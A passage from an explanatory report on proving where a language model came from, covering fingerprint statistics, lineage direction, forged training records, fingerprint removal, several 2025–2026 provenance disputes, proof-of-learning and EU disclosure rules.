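Real searches could be much larger. Hugging Face has more than a million public models, according to *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024).

If the investigator has a single named suspect, it is easier to work with odds:

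$$\text{odds after a match} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{d}{f}.$$

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports a detection rate above 81.2% and a false positive rate below 1.5% for a test that uses only a model's answers. At those limits, a match multiplies the odds that the suspect is a copy by 54. If other evidence already put the probability of copying at 50%, a match raises it to 98%. In a search through 10,000 candidates that include one copy, the same test would flag about 150 models that are not copies, and a flagged model would have about a 1 in 186 chance of being the copy.

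The odds before the test have to come from evidence other than the match. An access log or a former employee's statement might justify even odds. If the accuser picked the suspect because its answers looked familiar, those answers can't count again as the test result.

These calculations also assume that the investigator knows the false positive rate, and measuring a low rate takes many unrelated models. If none of $n$ unrelated models match, the true rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 models. Thakur and Khoury had seven unrelated models for their Llama 2 comparison, so the smallest p-value they could get by counting was 1/8, or 0.125. Code Llama scored 0.336 and all seven controls scored below 0.001, so few people would doubt the link. But that confidence depends on the size of the gap and an assumption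 about how much unrelated models' scores can vary.

The investigator can't fill out the list of controls with fine-tuned versions of the same few models. Thakur and Khoury point out that models with a common root are not independent, so a hundred versions of Mistral-7B are closer to one control than to a hundred. The exact tests based on hidden units and training order don't need other models as controls. They make their own comparisons by shuffling the units or the order, so they can produce the tiny p-values that a large search requires.

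### Real matches with other causes

The investigator can remove most of the coincidences by testing the eleven matching models again with new prompts, since a model that matched by luck will probably fail the second time. But more prompts don't rule out equifinality. If a model matched because it learned from the same text as the real parent, it will keep matching.

Shared training data can make even very different models give similar answers. Wu and colleagues compared Pythia with RWKV, which has a different, recurrent design but was trained on the same text collection. After correction for common tokens, their overlap score was 0.43, the same as between Pythia models of different sizes, while pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.15. Two Pythia models already scored 0.25 after 0.7% of training, when the larger one had the right answer among its most likely tokens for only about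 2% of factual questions. Shared factual knowledge therefore doesn't explain the early similarity.

Shared architecture can mislead a test of weights. Thakur and Khoury measured a raw cosine similarity of 0.158 between the weights of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which they count as independent models. The similarity between two lists of 50 million random numbers would typically be only about 0.0001 away from zero, so someone who used random numbers as the baseline would very confidently conclude that the models were related. The right baseline is other trained models, because the structure that all trained models share can't reveal ancestry. Used alone, that structure gave an AUC of 0.417, slightly worse than guessing.

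| What matches | Possible causes besides copying by the suspect | Evidence that could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Order of hidden units | A common ancestor, or copying in the other direction | Dated checkpoints from both developers |
| Answers | The same training text or the same teacher | Weights, or controls trained on that text |
| Training order | Separate training in a published order | Weights |
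| Tokenizer | A borrowed tokenizer | Weights |

A list of candidates that lacks the real parent creates a similar problem, because some other model will still rank first. When Wu and colleagues removed the true base model from their list in each of five searches, a relative from the same developer ranked first every time. When they also removed the closest relatives, the top two candidates scored within 1% of each other in four of the five searches. A near tie may therefore be a sign that the parent is missing, but nobody has yet set a reliable threshold.

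### Who copied whom?

A match between two models' weights doesn't show which one was copied from the other, so if company X accuses company Y of copying, Y can reply that X was the copier or that both started from a third model.

Adding the third model helps less than one might expect. Horwitz and colleagues found that the distance between two models' weights closely followed the number of fine-tuning steps between them, with a correlation of 0.99 in a family of 21 models. Suppose model C is 3 units from A and 4 units from B, while A and B are 5 units apart. Two unrelated changes to billions of weights are almost at right angles, so these distances suggest that C lies between the other two. But three histories fit them equally well:

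- A was the original, C came from A, and B came from C.
- B was the original, C came from B, and A came from C.
- C was the original, and A and B each came from C.

A reliable date for the oldest model would settle the matter, since every link must lead away from it. Without one, the investigator needs a feature that changes in a predictable direction during training. Horwitz and colleagues used kurtosis, which measures how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. They added it up over the layers:

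$$k = \sum_{\text{layers}} \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big((w-\mu)^4\big)}{\big(\operatorname{mean}((w-\mu)^2)\big)^2},$$

where $w$ stands for the weights in a layer and $\mu$ is their average. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and more outliers raise it. In their experiments, outliers became more common during broad, general training and less common during specialised fine-tuning. Of two related models, the one with more outliers is therefore the parent if the child was specialised, and the child if the later training was general.

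On three collections of 105 image models, this method got between 94% and 100% of the links right, including their direction. But the investigator has to know which kind of training took place to choose the right rule. For five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the researchers reversed the usual fine-tuning rule because later versions were more general, and they recovered every link but one. The usual rule would have put the versions in reverse order. It isn't obvious which rule fits a model like Code Llama, whose further training was specialised but used 500 billion tokens.

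Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, found the direction without using weights. Their method relies on a child inheriting its parent's improved predictions of the parent's fine-tuning data. For each fine-tuning task, they measure how much better model $m$ predicts the examples than candidate parent $f$ does. A true parent should differ from its child by one clear gain and nothing else, so the score is

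$$s(f \to m) = \delta_{(1)} - \max\big(\delta_{(2)},\,|\delta_{\min}|\big),$$

where $\delta_{(1)}$ and $\delta_{(2)}$ are the two largest gains and $\delta_{\min}$ is the lowest value, which is negative if $m$ does worse on a task.

Suppose model A was trained from a base model on mathematics, model B was trained from A on translation, and model C was trained from the same base as A on summarisation. The gains here are invented to illustrate how the score works.

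| Suggested link | Mathematics | Translation | Summarisation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is B's parent | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| The base is B's parent | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C is B's parent | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| B is A's parent | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

The score identifies A as B's parent, rather than B as A's. If A were missing from the collection, the base would have the highest score and would be wrongly identified as B's parent. The method assumes that the collection includes every intermediate model and that the investigator knows all the fine-tuning tasks.

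Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 families of seven or nine models. They identified the right parent for 74% of models using the actual fine-tuning examples, but only 56% using similar ones. A simpler method, which compared the models' outputs and was given the identity of the original model, got 62% and 51% right in the same two cases. Measuring the distances between models' weights recovered every parent-child link, but not which model was the parent. A reliable date for the original would therefore help someone who has the weights more than any of these scores.

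Release dates can mislead about which of two matching models came first, since a company may keep a model private for months. Saved checkpoints are better evidence, especially if an outsider recorded when they existed. The original developer should be able to show checkpoints going back to random initial weights, while a copier's earliest checkpoint, unless faked, will already contain the other company's trained weights.

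### Forged training histories

A dishonest developer might fake the checkpoints or the list of training data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that even a complete set of weights doesn't determine which data produced them.

Their argument starts with the way a model learns from a batch of examples. Each example suggests a change to the weights, and the update is the average. If two texts suggest changing a weight by 2 and 6, the update is 4. Two other texts that suggest 3 and 5 give exactly the same update. A developer could go through its training record, replace every batch that contains a disputed text with a different batch that has nearly the same effect, and leave the weights untouched. The forged record passes a check if, at every step $t$,

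$$\lVert w_{t+1} - g(w_t, B'_t)\rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $w_t$ is the set of weights before the step, $B'_t$ is the substitute batch, $g$ performs the update, and $\varepsilon$ is the error the checker allows.

Thudi and colleagues compare the model to a Lego castle built from blocks borrowed from friends. If two friends own identical blocks, nobody can tell from the castle whose block was used. They were concerned with unlearning, where a company could claim to have removed someone's data without changing anything. They conclude that neither the weights nor a record of how the weights changed can prove that a text was absent from the training data, so an auditor has to verify the training process itself.

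In practice, the substitute batches have to match very closely, as Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. Repeating an honest training step gives slightly different weights, because computers round their sums and graphics chips may add the numbers in a different order. In standard 32-bit arithmetic on the same hardware, this error was no larger than about 10⁻⁶. When existing forging methods replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest error from repeating an honest step. In bfloat16, a less precise number format, it was still 100 times as large.

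Replacing one example was harder to detect. With batches of 100 in bfloat16, the error was sometimes about the same size as when nothing had been replaced. The error was smallest when the model already predicted the example well, because such examples barely affect the update.

Exact forgeries may be infeasible to find. For simple fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues proved that two different single examples can't produce the same update. Two different larger batches can if their inputs can be any numbers. But pixels in a real image take only certain values, and the researchers conjecture that finding a substitute batch within those values is computationally infeasible.

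The checker still has to choose the error limit $\varepsilon$. One small image model had an honest error of about 10⁻⁸ on one type of graphics chip, but the error could reach 10⁻⁶ between two types. With a limit of 10⁻⁸, the checker would reject an honest developer who had used a different type of chip, while a higher limit would make forgery easier.

This reply works for an auditor who has the full record and can rerun it, but the original argument still holds for an outsider who has only the finished weights. Large language models resemble the hardest cases in the experiments, since developers often train them in bfloat16 with very large batches. Rerunning every step would also take about as much computation as the original training. The largest model that Suliman and colleagues tested had fewer than 6 million weights.

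Showing that another training history could have produced a model is not evidence that it did. If a model can complete a random number that a newspaper hid in an article, its developer would have to explain what other text could have taught it that number. Forging a training history is a greater threat to a developer's claim that it did not use a text, because that claim usually depends on the developer's own records.

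### Removing and faking fingerprints

Someone who has copied a model may not need to forge a history if they can stop the fingerprint from working. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten recent schemes that identify a model from its answers. In their tests, the attacker had the model's weights, offered the model as an online service, and knew how each scheme worked but not the owner's secret choices.

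All of the owner's fingerprint queries failed for eight schemes, and 94% and 65% failed for the other two. The service remained almost as useful to ordinary customers. Two of the eight schemes relied on natural quirks of the model rather than planted marks, so both kinds of fingerprint can fail. Even when 65% of queries failed, an owner who sent enough of them could still build a case if the remaining replies would be very unlikely from an unrelated model.

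Some fingerprints disappear without any attempt to remove them. *KinGuard* (2026) tested several planted fingerprints. Two passes of ordinary fine-tuning on public instruction data erased one completely and made another unreliable. Merging the model with another model quickly erased both. Fingerprints planted with the paper's own method, which teaches the model a body of knowledge instead of a fixed reply, lasted better in these tests.

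Traces in the weights can be harder to suppress without hurting the model's performance. When Thakur and Khoury trained small networks to hide their ancestry, bringing the score down to the detection threshold made the networks 1.5% worse at their task, and pushing it reliably below the threshold made them 12% worse. They tested only tiny networks and one kind of attack, so the performance loss for a large language model could be very different. A copier can also defeat some weight tests without making the model any worse. For example, reordering the hidden units defeats the basic permutation test.

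A match can also mislead when the accuser is dishonest. A developer can prepare a fingerprint that also matches unrelated models, register it, and later use it to falsely claim ownership of someone else's model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) studied such claims, and *FIT-Print* (2025) tested them against three fingerprinting methods. With these fingerprints, independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer.

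An early registration date doesn't protect against this, because the false claim works against any model registered later. The method's measured false positive rate doesn't apply either, since it assumes an honestly chosen fingerprint. A neutral examiner could reduce the risk by choosing the test questions at random after both models are fixed and running the same test on independent controls.

An accuser could also copy the other side's public model, fine-tune it and present the result as an older original. A test of the weights would then correctly show that the two models are related, but only evidence about dates and earlier checkpoints could show which came first.

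### Why a failed match says less

The test in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* shows that a match can be much stronger evidence than a failed match. At the test's reported limits, a match multiplies the odds of descent by 54, while a failed match divides them by only about 5. Starting from even odds, the chance that the models are unrelated after a match is 2%, while the chance that they are related after a failed match is 16%.

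Those figures assume that nobody has interfered with detection. If a copier has cut the detection rate from 81.2% to 2%, a failed match is almost equally likely whether or not the suspect is a copy, so the probability that it is a copy stays at about 50%. The p-values of the exact tests likewise limit how often the tests flag an unrelated model, but don't guarantee that they will detect a related one.

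A test can also fail because the models have changed too much or because the test was designed for a different kind of model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* notes that long further training and removing parts of a network can substantially change traces in the weights. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that methods developed for text models had limited success in identifying models that also handle images or other media.

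A failed match is stronger evidence against copying when the test reliably detects the changes a copier could plausibly have made. Zhu and colleagues found every related pair among their 21 public models, so a negative result on unaltered weights of the same design is good evidence against descent, though not against distillation. A developer accused of copying would still do better to produce a training record that starts from random weights and let an auditor rerun parts of it.

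## What has settled real disputes over where a model came from?

In four public disputes since mid-2025, nobody has proved by testing a finished model that it was descended or distilled from another. One ended after the accused company opened its training records, and another when the accused company admitted the link. The other two are still open.

### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

On 1 January 2026, Seok-hyun Ko, who runs the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was one of five teams competing in a South Korean government project to build the country's own AI models, which had to be trained from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko had found a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' normalisation weights. Each layer rescales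 its activations to a standard size, then multiplies each one by a normalisation weight, which starts at 1 and changes during training.

Upstage answered the next day. Its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed the model's training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, and about 2,000 more watched online. Digital Today reported that he called the similarity a statistical illusion, because normalisation weights look alike in most language models.

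That argument was right, but some of his others were weaker. Kim fairly criticized the accusation for relying on weights that make up only about 0.0004% of the model. But he then concluded that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models, which doesn't follow, because Ko's comparison hadn't covered those weights. Kim also said that only about 80,000 of the 196,000 entries in Solar's tokenizer, or 41%, appeared in the other model's. The overlap is 53% of the other model's smaller vocabulary of about 150,000. Either way, it isn't strong evidence about descent, because someone who copies a model can replace its tokenizer, and developers can legitimately use another model's tokenizer in a model of their own.

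On 3 January, Ko apologised for making the accusation public before checking it further. His company later rechecked the numbers and withdrew the technical argument too.

### Why unrelated models scored 0.99

Suppose one model has the normalisation weights (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and another has (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9). Knowing whether a weight is high in the first model doesn't help to predict whether it is high in the second. But the cosine similarity is

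$$\frac{1.21+0.99+0.99+0.81}{1.21+0.81+1.21+0.81} = \frac{4.00}{4.04} \approx 0.99.$$

Nearly all of this arises because every weight is close to 1. Correlation first subtracts each model's average, which leaves (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives products that add up to zero, so the correlation is zero.

The same thing happens with thousands of weights. If two models have independent weights with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the cosine similarity is about

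$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2},$$

which is 0.99 for a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A standard deviation of 0.25 gives 0.94.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* found cosine similarities between 0.94 and 0.99 across the layers of Solar and GLM, all of which unrelated weights could easily have produced. The reanalysis also included two comparisons missing from the original accusation, one with INTELLECT-3, a model known to have been fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and one with Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model. The table gives the figures for each pair at the layer where its cosine similarity was highest.

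| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Parent and child | About 1.0 | About 1.0 |
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | About 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | About 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |

Each layer has 4,096 of these weights, so chance alone makes a correlation vary by about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. Sionic AI found that the correlation between Solar and GLM, averaged over all the layers, was 0.013 for matching layers and 0.011 for mismatched ones. If Solar had inherited its layers from GLM, the correlation should have been clearly higher for the matching layers.

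The low correlation removes the evidence for copying, but it doesn't prove that Solar was trained from scratch. INTELLECT-3 is an easy case because fine-tuning left more than 90% of the normalisation weights in most of its layers unchanged. A copier could also easily reset these weights to 1 and retrain them. Sionic AI itself concluded that normalisation weights alone can't decide the question. A test that compares hidden units, such as the permutation test, would cover far more of the model.

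The positive evidence for Upstage was therefore its training record. A comparison with a control model would have been enough to show that the accusation was unfounded, and anyone could have run it on the first day.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

A similar accusation, made in July 2025, ended much less clearly. A group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE descended from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It suggested that Huawei had used upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model by copying its blocks of hidden units to make the experts, then training the new model further.

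Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) provided the evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's four attention matrices (query, key, value and output). This gave each model four curves showing how the standard deviation changes from the first layer to the last. They rescaled each curve to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then correlated it with the matching curve from the other model.

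The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also gave similar curves for several pairs in which one model was known to be derived from the other, including a Qwen mixture-of-experts model and the smaller model Alibaba had upcycled to make it.

So the curves do seem to survive heavy modification, but there is little evidence on how often unrelated models match this well. The method reduces a matrix of millions of weights to a single number, so the whole attention comparison uses only 192 numbers from Qwen2.5-14B's 48 layers. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar spreads, so these numbers provide less evidence than 192 independent ones would.

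Smooth curves can match even when the models are unrelated. Suppose the spread rises by 0.001 per layer in one model and by 0.003 per layer in an unrelated one. Rescaling removes the difference in slope, so the correlation is exactly 1. Real curves are bumpier, but any trend that most models share will still raise the correlation. Unlike the permutation test, this method has no exact p-value to correct for that.

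The comparison with other models doesn't establish a low false positive rate, because it covered only twelve models, some of them related. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, not far below 0.927, and Yoon and colleagues attributed this to normal variation between models with similar training methods. They also found similar curves for the hidden-unit blocks of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, but again compared only the spread of the weights, not the units themselves.

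Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the claim on 5 July, a day after HonestAGI published it. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* quotes the lab as saying the model was not based on further training of another manufacturer's model. The lab also said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the analysis had been deleted from GitHub, though an archived copy survived. The deletion is not evidence for either side.

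Huawei did not respond by publicly showing its checkpoints, as Upstage later did, and the dispute remains unresolved. Both models' weights are public, so better tests are possible. If Huawei did upcycle Qwen, several experts in the same layer of Pangu might still contain recognisable versions of the same Qwen units, which would be hard to explain by a similar training method. Early checkpoints with reliable dates would help even more.

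### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model from another company's. A developer known as Fynn routed the software's traffic through a program on his own computer and read the requests. VentureBeat reported that one contained the model name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Fynn took "rl" to mean reinforcement learning.

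A name is weak evidence, because an engineer can call a model anything. This one was more convincing than most because it came from inside Cursor's system and hadn't been chosen to impress customers. It also wasn't the only evidence, since both companies confirmed the link. Cursor did so within hours, and one of its founders said that not mentioning the base model had been a mistake. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot said that Kimi K2.5 was the foundation and that Cursor had used it through an authorised commercial partnership.

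It is unclear whether any test of the model could have done as well. Outsiders didn't have Composer 2's weights, so they could only have tested its answers. Cursor said that about a quarter of the total compute had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into its own training. Compute doesn't directly measure how far the weights moved, but anyone comparing answers would have had to detect patterns left from Kimi after a great deal of later training.

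### Anthropic's accusations of distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic drew its evidence from its own logs and did not present any test of the three companies' trained models.

| Accused company | Exchanges | How Anthropic linked the accounts to it |
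|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

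Logs like these can be good evidence of who asked the questions, but they are less direct evidence of how the answers were used. For instance, a company might send 150,000 requests to compare Claude with its own model. Anthropic argued that the volume and repetitive structure of the prompts were unlike ordinary use. That makes training a likely purpose, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic's description because it published totals and summaries rather than the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips.

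The accusations grew during the year. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Euronext, described a letter dated 10 June in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put the figure for Alibaba at over 151 million between May and July, and added Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime to the accused companies.

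Some later evidence relates more directly to training. Anthropic said that SenseTime had used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so Anthropic's logs might show what Claude's answers were for. But SenseTime had also bought some of its Claude transcripts from outside sellers, and a provider can't find those by searching for the buyer's accounts. Finding nothing suspicious in a company's accounts is therefore weak evidence that the company didn't train on the provider's outputs.

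*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the public reaction in February was sceptical. Many commentators brought up Anthropic's own use of other people's writing, which doesn't bear on whether the accusation was true. Anthropic had announced no lawsuits at that point, so no court was going to examine the logs.

A more specific reply came in July, after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee who pointed out that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce made the same point about timing in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about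 the United States* (2026). Its spokesperson said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

The dates make it very unlikely that Fable's public version supplied much of K3's pretraining data. They are weaker evidence against Fable's use in the last stages of training, which can be short and, as Jang and colleagues found, can quickly give a model a new teacher's style. The dates also don't rule out older Claude models as a source. In September, Anthropic said that Moonshot had secretly passed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, mostly to the older Opus line, and had kept at least some of the answers for training.

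OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Accusations from two providers with separate logs are stronger evidence than an accusation from one, though both providers compete with Moonshot. Even convincing proof of distillation might not show theft in the legal sense. Several experts in Shen's report said that copyright doesn't protect a model's output, so the remaining claim would be a breach of the provider's terms of service.

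Providers could strengthen their case by connecting the logs to the models. Several of the accused companies publish their weights, so a provider could check whether a released model predicts the logged answers unusually well, as in the test by Chen and Du. The full test would take an enormous amount of computation at this scale, but a neutral examiner with the logs could try a version that needs less.

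### Rerunning parts of a training record

The Solar case ended well for Upstage because it had records to show. But a company writes its own records, so a dishonest one could forge them. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a way to check such records in *Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice* (2021).

During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with the settings and the exact examples used between checkpoints. A verifier first checks that the earliest weights look random. The verifier then repeats the training for some of the intervals, starting each from its saved checkpoint, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. To allow for rounding errors, the verifier accepts any difference below a set tolerance.

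If the training record has 1,000 equal intervals, rerunning ten of them takes 1% of the original computing. Jia and colleagues had the verifier check the intervals in which the weights changed most, because random checks would seldom catch a copier. Someone who stole a model could record random starting weights, jump straight to the stolen weights, and then train honestly. Only one interval in 1,000 would be false, and ten random checks would have a 1% chance of including it.

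The copier's answer is to avoid large changes. Let $D$ be the distance between the random start and the stolen weights, and $\varepsilon$ the verifier's tolerance. The copier draws a straight line between the two and saves false checkpoints along it, no more than $\varepsilon$ apart. This takes

$$N \ge \frac{D}{\varepsilon}$$

intervals. With a distance of 50 and a tolerance of 0.01, 5,000 would do. The copier also records a learning rate so close to zero that the training in each interval should barely move the weights. When the verifier reruns an interval, the weights stay where they were, the next checkpoint is 0.01 away, and the check passes. Nobody has trained anything.

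In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several of the scheme's inventors, described attacks that exploit small updates. They also showed that a faker can add a few large, honest updates so that the verifier checks those instead of the false ones. An earlier attack, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), altered the training examples slightly so that rerunning a step would give a result close to a false checkpoint.

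A verifier can stop the crude version of the attack by checking for warning signs, such as a tiny learning rate or a model that improves in an implausible way. However, Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theoretical understanding of training.

### Proofs of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the broader problem of proving which data produced a model. The developer gives a verifier a full account of the training, including the data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier tests that account in several ways.

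As a safeguard, a developer can commit to the random seed in advance by publishing its hash, a short string computed from the seed that would almost certainly be different for any other seed. Since the seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the data, the developer can't choose either later to fit a false story. Someone who copied a model can't pass off the stolen weights as random starting weights, because the seed wouldn't generate them.

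Another test uses the fact that models temporarily fit text they were recently trained on better than other text. Suppose the developer claims to have trained the model on a batch of documents between two checkpoints. The verifier measures the loss on those documents at both checkpoints, and does the same for similar documents that the model was not due to be trained on until later.

| Documents | Loss at first checkpoint | Loss at second checkpoint | Fall |
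|---|---|---|---|
| Listed for this interval | 2.90 | 2.84 | 0.06 |
| Listed for a later interval | 2.90 | 2.88 | 0.02 |

General improvement accounts for a fall of about 0.02, and the remaining 0.04 suggests that the model did train on the listed documents. Effects of this size are realistic, judging by what Banaei and colleagues measured soon after their model had seen a document. The test takes little compute, because the verifier only has to run the model, not train it. It works far better than membership inference usually does on a finished model, because the verifier has a checkpoint from before the documents appeared and can average over many documents.

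Choi and colleagues found that their checks caught the attacks on proof-of-learning that were known at the time. The memorisation test is better at exposing documents that a developer listed but didn't use than documents it used but didn't list, because a verifier can't measure the loss on a document they don't know about. Rerunning the training interval might reveal that something is missing, but only if the unlisted documents moved the weights by more than the tolerance.

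Later work has tried to remove the tolerance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the developer train at higher precision than necessary and record how borderline numbers were rounded. A verifier with a different type of graphics chip could use that record to reproduce the training exactly. Because the results would have to match exactly, a false checkpoint 0.01 away from the right one would fail. They showed this on models with up to about 117 million weights.

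Another approach uses cryptography instead of rerunning the training. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing inputs such as its training data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) achieved this for an image model with 10 million weights. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and Solar is thousands of times larger than that model.

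All these methods have to be in place during training. They would do little to settle a dispute like the one over Pangu unless the developer had kept the right records and could show that they were made before the dispute began.

### What a signature proves

A developer can also sign a model's files by computing a hash of each file and signing the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone who downloads the model can use the matching public key to confirm that the key's owner signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a standard tool for this in April 2025.

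A signature doesn't show how the developer trained the model. Someone could sign a stolen model as easily as an original one. If EleutherAI had signed the Pythia model that Kuditipudi and colleagues found to be mislabelled, the signature would still have passed every check.

Signatures are more useful for establishing dates. If a developer signs each checkpoint during training and a public log records the time, nobody can later claim to have made those checkpoints earlier than the log shows. That would help show which of two related models came first. The log needs only hashes of the weights, so the developer can keep the model private.

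### Disclosure rules and outside assessors

The EU's AI Act now requires some disclosure even if no one has made an accusation. Companies that have put a new general-purpose model on the European market since August 2025 must publish a summary of its training content. Those with older models have until August 2027.

The European Commission's template for the summary covers both descent and distillation. A company that modified an existing general-purpose model must name it. A company that trained on text generated by other models must say so and name any of those models that are general-purpose and on the market. If Instella-MoE fell under the rule, its summary would have to mention the Qwen models that generated its DPO pairs. Companies also list the web domains that supplied the most text, generally the top 10%, though small firms can list fewer. A newspaper might learn from this list that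 a developer had collected its site, but not which articles.

The rule could also apply to a case like Cursor's. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. By Cursor's account, its own training used about three times as much compute as was used to train the Kimi base. If regulators counted Composer 2 as a general-purpose model, Cursor would have to name Kimi K2.5 in a public document.

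Companies write these summaries themselves, so a false one could look just like an honest one. The Commission can ask for more detailed technical documentation, which companies don't have to publish, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine them for breaking the rules. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access that may include the source code. The Commission decides whether these experts will ask for checkpoints and rerun parts of the training.

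Outside assessors who work with a developer's consent see only what the developer agrees to show them, which may be its statements rather than its records. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model and its training. Such answers are easier to obtain than logs, and the developer can be held to them later, but an assessor can't use them to rerun any training step.
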